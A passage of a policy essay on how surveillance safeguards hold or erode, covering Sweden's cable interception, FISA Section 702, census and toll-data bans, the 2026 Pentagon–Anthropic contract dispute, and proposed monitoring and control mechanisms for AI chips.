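| Split keys | Misuse by one insider, or theft from one key holder | New data could use a single key; old data would stay protected |
| Public logs | Secret misuse by insiders and quiet rollback, mainly by deterrence | The system could stop recording some actions |
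| Proofs that reveal one fact | Insiders and outsiders learning more than the permitted answer | The system could ask other questions or demand the underlying data |

Deletion is the strongest of these safeguards because even a future parliament cannot permit new uses of data that no longer exists. It works only if every copy is erased, and outsiders usually have to take the operator's word for that. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) made this point about TraceTogether, arguing that erasing data from a server is more complex than dragging a file to the bin.

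Split keys rely on secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5. Someone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives three people the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any value. To require *k* people instead of two, the designer uses a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Apple's threshold of about 30 matches used the same principle.

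Troncoso and colleagues suggested using secret sharing to split each Bluetooth ID across many weak broadcasts, so that a phone would need to receive several to reconstruct it. They estimated that, with suitable settings, a phone within 5 metres would succeed more than 99.9% of the time within five minutes, and an ordinary eavesdropper 16 metres away less than 1% of the time. Splitting a key among people is less dependable because they can agree to combine their shares. Clipper's two key holders were both agencies of one government, so the split would have done little to stop that government's leaders from changing the policy.

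Engineers can build a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the earlier ones, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and outsiders who keep a copy of the latest one would notice. But this protects only what people enter. If officers typed "investigation" as the reason for every plate-reader search, the log still wouldn't show why they searched. Logs of software are more useful here. If phones refuse any update whose fingerprint is not in a public log, a company can't secretly send one suspect a special version, though it can still send a bad version to everybody.

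Cryptographic proofs can confirm a fact while hiding the data behind it. For example, a person's phone could hold a birth date signed by the government and prove to a website that its owner is over 18, without disclosing the date. Engineers have proposed similar checks for AI chips. These proofs limit only what each answer reveals, so a website allowed to ask about every age in turn could still work out the year of birth. Mayer and Kulshrestha, who had warned that anyone could swap the list in the scanner they had built, later worked with Sarah Scheffler on proofs about such lists. Outside groups could certify that they had approved a list, and the operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it. This would make a secret swap harder, but wouldn't help if the approving groups agreed to the new targets.

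All these techniques leave power with whoever controls the updates. Exposure notification protected people from their health ministries partly because Apple and Google fixed the rules for generating keys in the operating system, where a government's app couldn't change them. But the two companies could have changed those rules themselves on more than a billion phones. Defenders of scanning argue that because a phone maker can already install anything, a scanner adds little to what a government could demand.

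It matters whether the capability already exists. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, arguing that the government could not force it to create a tool that didn't exist. The court never settled the question, because the FBI paid outsiders to break into the phone. A company that already runs a scanner would have a harder time using Apple's argument against an order to add one more entry to the scanner's list.

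## Can laws and contracts hold a system to its purpose?

Whoever controls a system's updates can undo most of its technical limits, so keeping those limits in place also requires rules that bind the controllers. Parliaments can set such rules by statute, and suppliers can set them by contract. A strict rule isn't hard to write at the start, when critics are watching, but it is tested years later, when the people running the system have learned exactly which rules get in their way.

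### Sweden's cable surveillance

In 2008 Sweden gave its signals intelligence agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), the power to collect communications from fibre-optic cables. Phone and internet companies send all cross-border cable traffic to collection points, where software picks out the signals that match approved search terms. The law allows collection for eight purposes, such as surveying foreign military threats and international terrorism, and a special court must approve each mission, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

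The plan met fierce opposition, and the government responded by separating military intelligence from police work. According to Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay, neither the Security Service nor the national police could direct the FRA's collection, though they could receive reports relevant to their work.

That limit lasted about four years. From January 2013 both bodies could tell the FRA which phenomena to look into, but they could not ask it to target only one named person. The change was meant to help them get information from abroad about terrorism and serious international crime. The government maintained that this still complied with a ban on using foreign intelligence to carry out police tasks. To compensate, lawmakers barred the police from receiving intelligence about matters in an ongoing criminal investigation.

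The new limit lasted about six years. The government came to regard it as impractical because if the FRA's reports about a planned terrorist attack led the police to open an investigation, the FRA would have to stop reporting. In 2019 lawmakers removed the limit and instead barred the police and the Security Service from using the intelligence in criminal investigations and, generally, from giving it to officers working on them.

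There was a good argument for the 2019 change, since a rule that cuts off warnings just when a plot starts to look serious is hard to defend. But lawmakers had added the rule to offset the 2013 change, and the police kept the power to direct collection after the rule was removed. Only an instruction about which officers may see and use a report remained of the original limit, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether anyone was following it.

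Sweden also loosened another safeguard. A 2007 law let the Security Service wiretap people who had not yet committed a crime if there were "particular reasons to assume" that they would commit certain serious ones. An official evaluation found this standard difficult to meet, since real evidence of a future crime would usually justify an ordinary investigation. In 2015 lawmakers replaced it with a "significant risk" standard, and set an even lower one for members of an organisation likely to commit such crimes.

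In each case, officials could point to something the safeguard had stopped them from doing. Any limit that has an effect will produce such examples, and the agency has records of them. People defending the limit have much less to show, because the abuses it prevented leave no records.

In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive tapping only of suspected foreign terrorists whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. After Prime Minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered including Swedish citizens but called further exceptions "out of the question". The limit lasted more than 30 years. When the government went beyond it with the 2007 law, it cited the old law as evidence that the new one had a precedent.

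Courts outside Sweden, however, have required tighter limits. A 2012 law let Swedish law enforcement agencies approve their own access to stored phone records. In 2019 lawmakers gave that decision to prosecutors, because the European Union's highest court had required approval by a court or an independent authority. Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough but considers the change an improvement.

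The European Court of Human Rights, a separate body, ruled on the cable system itself. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation, complained in 2008, and a first panel unanimously found no violation in 2018. On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber disagreed, with two of its 17 judges dissenting. It found three faults:

- Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data.
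- The FRA did not have to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners.
- The inspectorate that reviewed complaints also took part in operational decisions, and did not give reasons for its findings.

None of these faults concerned the police, so the ruling did not restore either of the limits Sweden had removed. The court also accepted that a country may intercept communications in bulk if it has adequate safeguards at every stage.

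Mark Klamberg argues in *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) that the judges looked at the rules but not at how the FRA and its special court apply them. He points out that a permit specifies which fibres the FRA may tap, but the law does not limit their number or consider how much traffic they carry. When Klamberg and other experts examined the system in 2009, one fibre could carry the traffic of about 200,000 internet users, and they expected this to rise to 1.6 million by 2011. The same permit would then reach eight times as many people with no change in the law.

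### Searches for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. This includes their calls and messages with Americans. The law bars the agencies from targeting Americans, but officials can search the collected communications using an American's name, phone number or email address. The infrastructure needed to spy on foreigners therefore also makes Americans' messages searchable without a warrant.

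The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, publishes a yearly estimate of how many such searches the FBI makes:

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 853,000 |
| 2021 | about 2.96 million |
| 2022 | about 119,000 |
| 2023 | about 57,000 |
| 2024 | about 5,500 |

A large part of the 2021 peak came from one investigation, in which the FBI looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. Other searches were much harder to justify. In a ruling made public in May 2023, the court that supervises Section 702 described more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 Capitol attack, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This was insider misuse on a large scale, though the FBI blamed much of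 it on staff misunderstanding the rules.

Changing the default probably did much to bring the numbers down. Until 2021, agents who searched the FBI's ordinary files also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI then made agents opt in, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years, required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that the government can order to help with collection.

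Here the infrastructure stayed in place while its safeguards became tighter, and recorded searches fell by more than 99% in three years. This is strong evidence that safeguards do not always erode. The true number of searches may not have fallen as far, because in 2024 the Justice Department learned of an FBI tool that let staff filter the data by person without recording a search. In 2025 the FBI's new leadership also closed the separate office that had audited these searches.

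Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Republicans who wanted more privacy defeated five-year and 18-month renewals (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress then extended the law for ten days (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension*, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required written FBI statements about searches for Americans (ABC News, 2026).

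The Washington Times (2026) reported that the bill did not require a warrant and that the Senate declined to take it up. The bill also contained an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, and Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) had identified that ban as an obstacle. The two chambers instead agreed to a further extension to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

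Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, used the deadline to press for information. He supported the extension only after the two senior members of the intelligence committee joined him in a letter about a secret ruling the surveillance court issued on 17 March, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

In June another temporary extension failed, with members of both parties opposed, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the law lapsed. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Some Democrats apparently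 trusted the safeguards only while they trusted the people in charge. The law's expiry date gave them a chance to act on their distrust that a permanent law would not have.

But the collection did not stop. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* explains that this approval remains valid after the statute expires. The agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired.

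In November, supporters were planning to renew the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill before a new Congress with Democratic majorities took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, urged colleagues to finish before January because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

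### Limits that have lasted

Some rules have held for much longer. Congress suspended the confidentiality of the American census during the Second World War, and the bureau released individual records, but the protection was restored after the war. A 1954 law forbids the Census Bureau to share anything that identifies a person, even with other parts of the government, and employees who break it can go to prison. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the government demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files, but Congress protected those copies too the following year. In 1980 FBI agents took a search warrant to a census office in Colorado. An employee held them off until senior officials had settled the matter, and the agents did not get the forms.

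The census confidentiality rule still does not cover statistics about small areas. After the September 2001 attacks, the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of people of Arab ancestry by city and ZIP code. This was legal, as were the bureau's counts of Japanese Americans in 1942.

Germany has charged lorries to use its motorways since 2005. The system records where lorries travel, and cameras on gantries photograph number plates to catch drivers who haven't paid. This data would be useful to detectives. After a local court let investigators obtain some of it, parliament made it explicit in the law that nobody may pass on, use or seize the data under any other statute. Interior ministers and police chiefs have asked for access after serious crimes but have not got it.

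The hardest case involved a gunman who fired at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways over about five years. Because of the ban on using toll records, the police eventually put up their own number-plate readers along the roads he seemed to use, and in 2013 they arrested a lorry driver. The ban probably delayed the arrest, and another victim could have died in the meantime. It also kept the police from getting a permanent record of the country's freight traffic, since they watched only a few stretches of road for one investigation.

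Both rules are flat bans, with no exception for serious crime that officials could later stretch. The American law on tax records has such an exception, and the government relied on it when it sent taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. Singapore's law on police access to contact-tracing data at least fixed its exceptions in advance. A flat ban is also easier to defend in public, because anyone can see when a minister proposes to break it. The Swedish changes, by contrast, concerned standards of proof and the routing of reports, which few voters follow.

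The people who hold the data also have their own reasons to resist sharing it. The Census Bureau needs the public to answer truthfully, and a toll operator gains nothing from helping detectives. By contrast, the FRA and the Swedish police both wanted the intelligence to reach the police. Detectives also usually have other ways to investigate, which probably makes a ban easier to maintain.

People remember these two cases because they succeeded, so the features they share could be a coincidence. Sweden's refusal to extend preventive tapping was also firm and principled, but the country abandoned it after the terrorist attacks of the 2000s. Census confidentiality survived the same period, but the government had set it aside during an earlier war.

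### What a small yearly risk adds up to

A safeguard can look safe in any one year and still be unlikely to outlast the infrastructure. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government lifts a certain safeguard. The chance that the safeguard survives 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so there is about a 45% chance that the government lifts it within that time.

The 2% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, that one year's outcome does not affect the next, and that the infrastructure works for the whole 30 years. It counts a safeguard as lost the first time someone lifts it, even if a later parliament restores it. Lifting a safeguard does not necessarily lead to abuse. Sweden's police, for example, may have used their new access only against terrorists.

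Real safeguards vary widely in how long they last. The two Swedish limits on police involvement lasted about four and six years, which would fit a yearly risk closer to 20%. The census law has lasted 72 years. But a safeguard with a yearly risk of 2% has about a 23% chance of lasting that long, so the survival of one law is only weak evidence that its yearly risk is below 2%.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the long-term estimate. If every safeguard faces a yearly risk of 2%, the chance that a randomly chosen one fails within 30 years is about 45%. If half are perfectly secure and the other half face a yearly risk of 4%, the average is still 2%, but that chance drops to about 35%. The risk also varies over time, because governments tend to loosen limits after an attack or at the start of a war, so a run of quiet years is less reassuring than it seems.

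Extra safeguards help if misuse requires someone to lift all of them. If three independent safeguards each have a 2% chance of being lifted in any year, the chance of losing all three within 30 years is about 9%, although the chance of losing at least one is 84%. But safeguards in the same statute are not independent. If a government can repeal all three in one bill, the risk goes back to 45%, the same as for a single safeguard.

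Ending the system early changes the result more reliably:

| Arrangement | Chance that someone lifts the safeguard while the system is running |
|---|---|
| Runs for 30 years | 45% |
| Comes up for renewal every five years, with a one-in-five chance each time that lawmakers end it | 30% |
| Dismantled after ten years | 18% |
| Dismantled after five years | 10% |

The second row assumes that the system stops when the law expires. Collection under Section 702 did not, and the companies' equipment and the stored messages would still exist if collection ended in March 2027. Legislators can also loosen the rules when they renew a law, as Congress did in 2024 when it extended the duty to help to more companies. So an expiry date protects people best if it applies to the equipment and the data as well as the legal power. This is practical for a contact-tracing system but much less practical for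 telephone interception, because the police will always have suspects to investigate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract can limit a use that the law allows. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well such a limit holds.

The department had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background, which is mostly undisputed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The latter means using weapons that select and kill people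 without human control.

These terms were purely contractual. Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not see into, and the company could not change the model or shut it off once it was installed. If officials had used it to sift Americans' data, Anthropic would probably not have known. Converting the system to that use would therefore have taken almost no money or time, and the contract protected people only because officials and their contractors preferred not to break it.

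In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic argued that the law was out of date because "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and Congress had not written the existing rules with that in mind. It also thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons alone, and feared that the model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

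The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier deciding how the military could use its software. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could phone the company for permission to make an exception, an alarming arrangement in the middle of an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which he took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the questions concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called Michael's interpretation a misunderstanding, and Amodei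 had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon on democratic grounds. It argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to the public for how they fight. This is a serious point, since voters did not choose a supplier's restrictions and cannot change them, however wise those restrictions may be. But it is a better argument for buying from someone else than for punishing a company that declines to sell.

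Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

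### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours OpenAI announced it would supply the Pentagon instead. Its contract allowed use "for all lawful purposes", but the company said its models would not power mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It cited the surveillance laws and weapons policy named in the contract, its decision to provide the models only through the cloud, its control over its technical safeguards, and the involvement of its staff.

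*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that these terms would prevent much. American agencies can legally buy personal data from companies and analyse most of it as they like, and with AI they no longer need enough staff to read it all. The main constraint on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

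OpenAI answered that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The post replied that the clause permitting all lawful purposes does not include that limit, and that courts would not normally read one into it. If the post is right, any rollback of legal safeguards also weakens the contract, without the supplier signing anything. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it was adding wording against intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. That would close part of the gap but leave the difficult case of Americans' messages that agencies collect while targeting foreigners.

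The technical safeguards could matter more than the contract's wording, because a model that refuses to score citizens by loyalty limits its user even if the contract permits such scoring. But the guest post reported finding no published term that entitled OpenAI to block a lawful use, and the Pentagon had just broken with a supplier because it wanted to forbid two lawful uses.

### What the courts decided

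Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to do the same on 8 April. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

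On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

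On 25 September the Washington court ruled the other way, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that good intentions were irrelevant. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use an old version forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

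Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

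Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought Congress meant the 2018 law to cover deliberate sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. While the majority's ruling stands, a supplier that wants to keep a restriction must be able to afford to lose its sales to the Pentagon and to contractors who use its product in defence work, but the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier willing to sell without the restriction.

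## What else could the monitoring of AI chips be used for?

Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract, because it could neither monitor the model in use nor switch it off. Some engineers and legislators want to build similar monitoring and control into the chips that run AI models. Their purpose is usually narrow, such as catching smugglers or checking that developers report their largest training runs, but several of the functions they propose could be used for much more.

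### Why chips are a point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make an AI model. People can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing and send them anywhere, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large AI data centres are easy to detect because they hold thousands of chips and use a lot of power; suppliers can refuse to sell to a particular buyer; officials can count chips and measure how much they compute; and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

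The concentration of the AI chip industry also makes a new function easy to spread. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A government that persuades or orders Nvidia to add a function will get it into a large share of the world's new AI chips with the cooperation of very few people.

One argument for monitoring high-end AI chips is that there are few of them. In 2023 they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Controls on these chips need not affect phones or laptops, and are far narrower than the monitoring of whole populations that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered as a defence against catastrophe. But the same chips compute AI models' answers to people's private questions, so a function that inspected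 a chip's work closely enough could reveal those conversations.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI hardware that reports on its use or enforces rules about it. O'Gara and colleagues note that an update to the firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, may be enough to add one to an existing chip. If so, chips already in data centres have some unplanned overhang.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

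A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them from a data centre abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's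 H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together towards it.

In practice a provider has to find out who each customer is, who ultimately owns it and how much computing power it uses. The rule also covers later changes of use, so the provider has to keep checking. A spy agency or a competitor could use these records to learn which start-up was preparing to train a large model. A provider that can turn customers away by nationality could also turn them away on any other ground. The government decides who is on the list of barred customers, and it could add a disfavoured research group without any other change to the checking system. The provider holds the records and can close the group's account.

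Cloud companies already know who pays them and can close any account, so the rule mainly adds information about ownership and a routine for sorting customers by nationality. It may also affect the data centers themselves, since Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing that serves the listed countries from the rest.

### Location verification

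A regulator could check where a chip is by timing its replies. For example, a server in Singapore could send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. A chip on the island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km away and would need about 20 milliseconds to reply.

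A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may just be congested. The test fails altogether if someone extracts the chip's private key and puts it in another machine in Singapore.

Nvidia already has a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates chips' location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. When Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, it was an optional service for monitoring chip performance. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits.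 In less than a year, a company's decision alone had turned a maintenance tool into a condition of doing business and part of export enforcement. The change is lawful, and many people will think it sensible.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues give roughly that number as an example of what a developer uses to train one leading model, so most AI chips are still not covered.

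An enemy could use a live map of AI data centres to choose targets, and an investor could use it to see how fast a company was expanding. The map would be much less dangerous to individuals than a record of phone locations, because it would not show where any person was. Performance data is more revealing than location data, because it shows how heavily a customer is using its chips and when that use changes.

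There are narrower ways to catch smugglers. Nvidia inspects chips at customers' sites after delivery, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden trackers in selected shipments. Inspections leave almost no new capability behind, but they show only where the chips were on the day of the visit, and nobody can inspect every data centre every week.

A basic location check only reports where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues also describe versions in which a regulator could deactivate a chip found in a prohibited country, or the chip could work out its own location and restrict itself. With either version, whoever edits the map of prohibited places could disable a whole region's chips.

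### Metering computation

A chip could also count its own operations. A protected part of the chip would sign the count, and a regulator would check the signature. The restricted use of this count is to confirm what developers report about large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

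An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a real training run it might run at 40% of that speed. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Each chip's meter would read about 10^21 operations, the same as it would after a month of any other heavy work. A regulator who wants to find large training runs therefore has to know which chips were working together and what they were working on.

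That need leads to more intrusive functions. "Workload classification" estimates what a group of chips is doing from signs such as how many there are, how steadily they run near full speed and how they exchange data. "Detailed workload verification" examines the model or its training data, for instance to check whether the data includes material on building weapons.

The overhang grows as the monitoring reveals more. A simple count could support a tax on computing but discloses little else. Classifying the chips' work could show a government which foreign laboratories were training new models. A program that tests training data for weapons material could, given a different list, test it for banned history or criticism of the ruling party, just as client-side scanning could look for pictures other than those it was built to find.

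O'Gara and colleagues propose the meter for safety, but they also suggest a commercial use. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. Monitoring could help a chipmaker stop customers from using its cheap chips in place of its expensive ones. Nobody has yet built the meter. The regulator or auditor would receive the signed counts, but the chipmaker would design the meter and probably install the keys.

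Developers could try to cheat by splitting a training run among several data centres or adding pointless computation to disguise it. A regulator might respond by demanding more detailed data, which would widen the overhang.

### Limits on how chips are connected

Training a leading model requires many chips to exchange data very quickly. If each chip had to identify itself to the others before exchanging data, a developer could prove which chips had taken part in a training run. The same technique could limit how many chips work together. The restricted use is to stop unauthorised groups from assembling a supercomputer while letting them use their chips for smaller jobs.

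O'Gara and colleagues discuss two designs. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip can exchange data with only a limited number of others, and a trusted body such as a regulator can change that limit. The chips check the cap from time to time and cut connections if it has been lowered.

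With the fixed set, the manufacturer sets the limit once, so a later government could convert little to other uses. But chips in large clusters often fail, and replacing one is difficult if the others connect only to the original chips. The adjustable cap is more convenient, but the ability to adjust it creates almost all of the extra overhang, because whoever controls the cap has power over the size of every customer's computer. A government could lower the cap for a company it disliked and raise it for a competitor.

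Encrypting the links between chips also makes AI models harder to steal. It may not last as a limit on training, because researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections, and a few tampered devices might be enough to join two groups of chips that the regulator thinks are separate.

### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which is a cryptographically signed message that permits that chip to do a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when the allowance runs out. It doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator, because the owner can load the next licence by any convenient means. At the speed in the example above, a licence for 10^21 operations would last about a month.

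Chip licensing might be meant only to make smuggled chips useless or to ensure that an untrusted owner keeps to safety rules. But whoever issues the licences could also use it to cut off a country during a trade dispute or a company that refused a contract term.

An official could disable a company's chips by failing to renew their licence and blaming a backlog, whereas misusing a database takes an act, such as running a search. An owner can decline an update that would disable an ordinary chip, but can't stop a licence from expiring. A long licence is therefore an important safeguard, because a company with a year left has time to go to court, while one with a month left probably doesn't. But a year-long licence would also let a smuggled chip run for a year.

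### Reporting and disabling

| Mechanism | Could it stop a chip? | Who would hold the control? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | No, but the provider can close an account | Cloud provider, using the government's list | American rule in force |
| Location verification | Only if someone adds a function that acts on the answer | Chipmaker or regulator | Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips |
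| Metering | No | Regulator or auditor | Signed counts look feasible; reliable classification needs research |
| Fixed set | It limits connections permanently | Manufacturer | Research proposal |
| Adjustable cap | It can cut a chip off from others | Regulator | Research proposal |
| Offline licensing | Yes | Licence issuer | Research proposal, though Intel has sold server chips with features that a paid licence unlocks |

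The risk of being caught is a smaller obstacle to misusing a chip's reporting function than to misusing its shutdown function. A data centre's owner might never learn that an intelligence agency had read its location and usage records. Disabling chips does more damage, but the owner would notice at once because the machines would stop.

A remote switch would give a government little extra power over data centres on its own territory, because it can already order them to close and send the police if the operators refuse. It cannot send the police to a data centre in another country, so the switch would give it a new power there. Foreign buyers therefore have the most reason to worry about such a switch.

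### Building options for later governments

Sastry and colleagues take such dangers seriously. The unintended consequences they name are threats to personal privacy, leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information, and the concentration of power. They also give reasons why the controls might fail. Better algorithms and hardware could reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, some specialised models may be dangerous with very little computing power, and the targets of the controls have an incentive to smuggle chips or build their own supply chains. They propose five guardrails:

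1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
2. Research and use practices and technologies that preserve privacy.
3. Use controls on computing only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
4. Periodically review which technologies are under control.
5. Give every control substantive and procedural safeguards.

Designers can exclude small-scale computing through hardware. If only data-centre chips have the monitoring function, no change of policy will extend it to laptops that people already own. But if the exclusion is only a number in a regulation, officials can change it quickly. The American remote-access rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. In a periodic review, officials may add new chips to a list as well as remove old ones.

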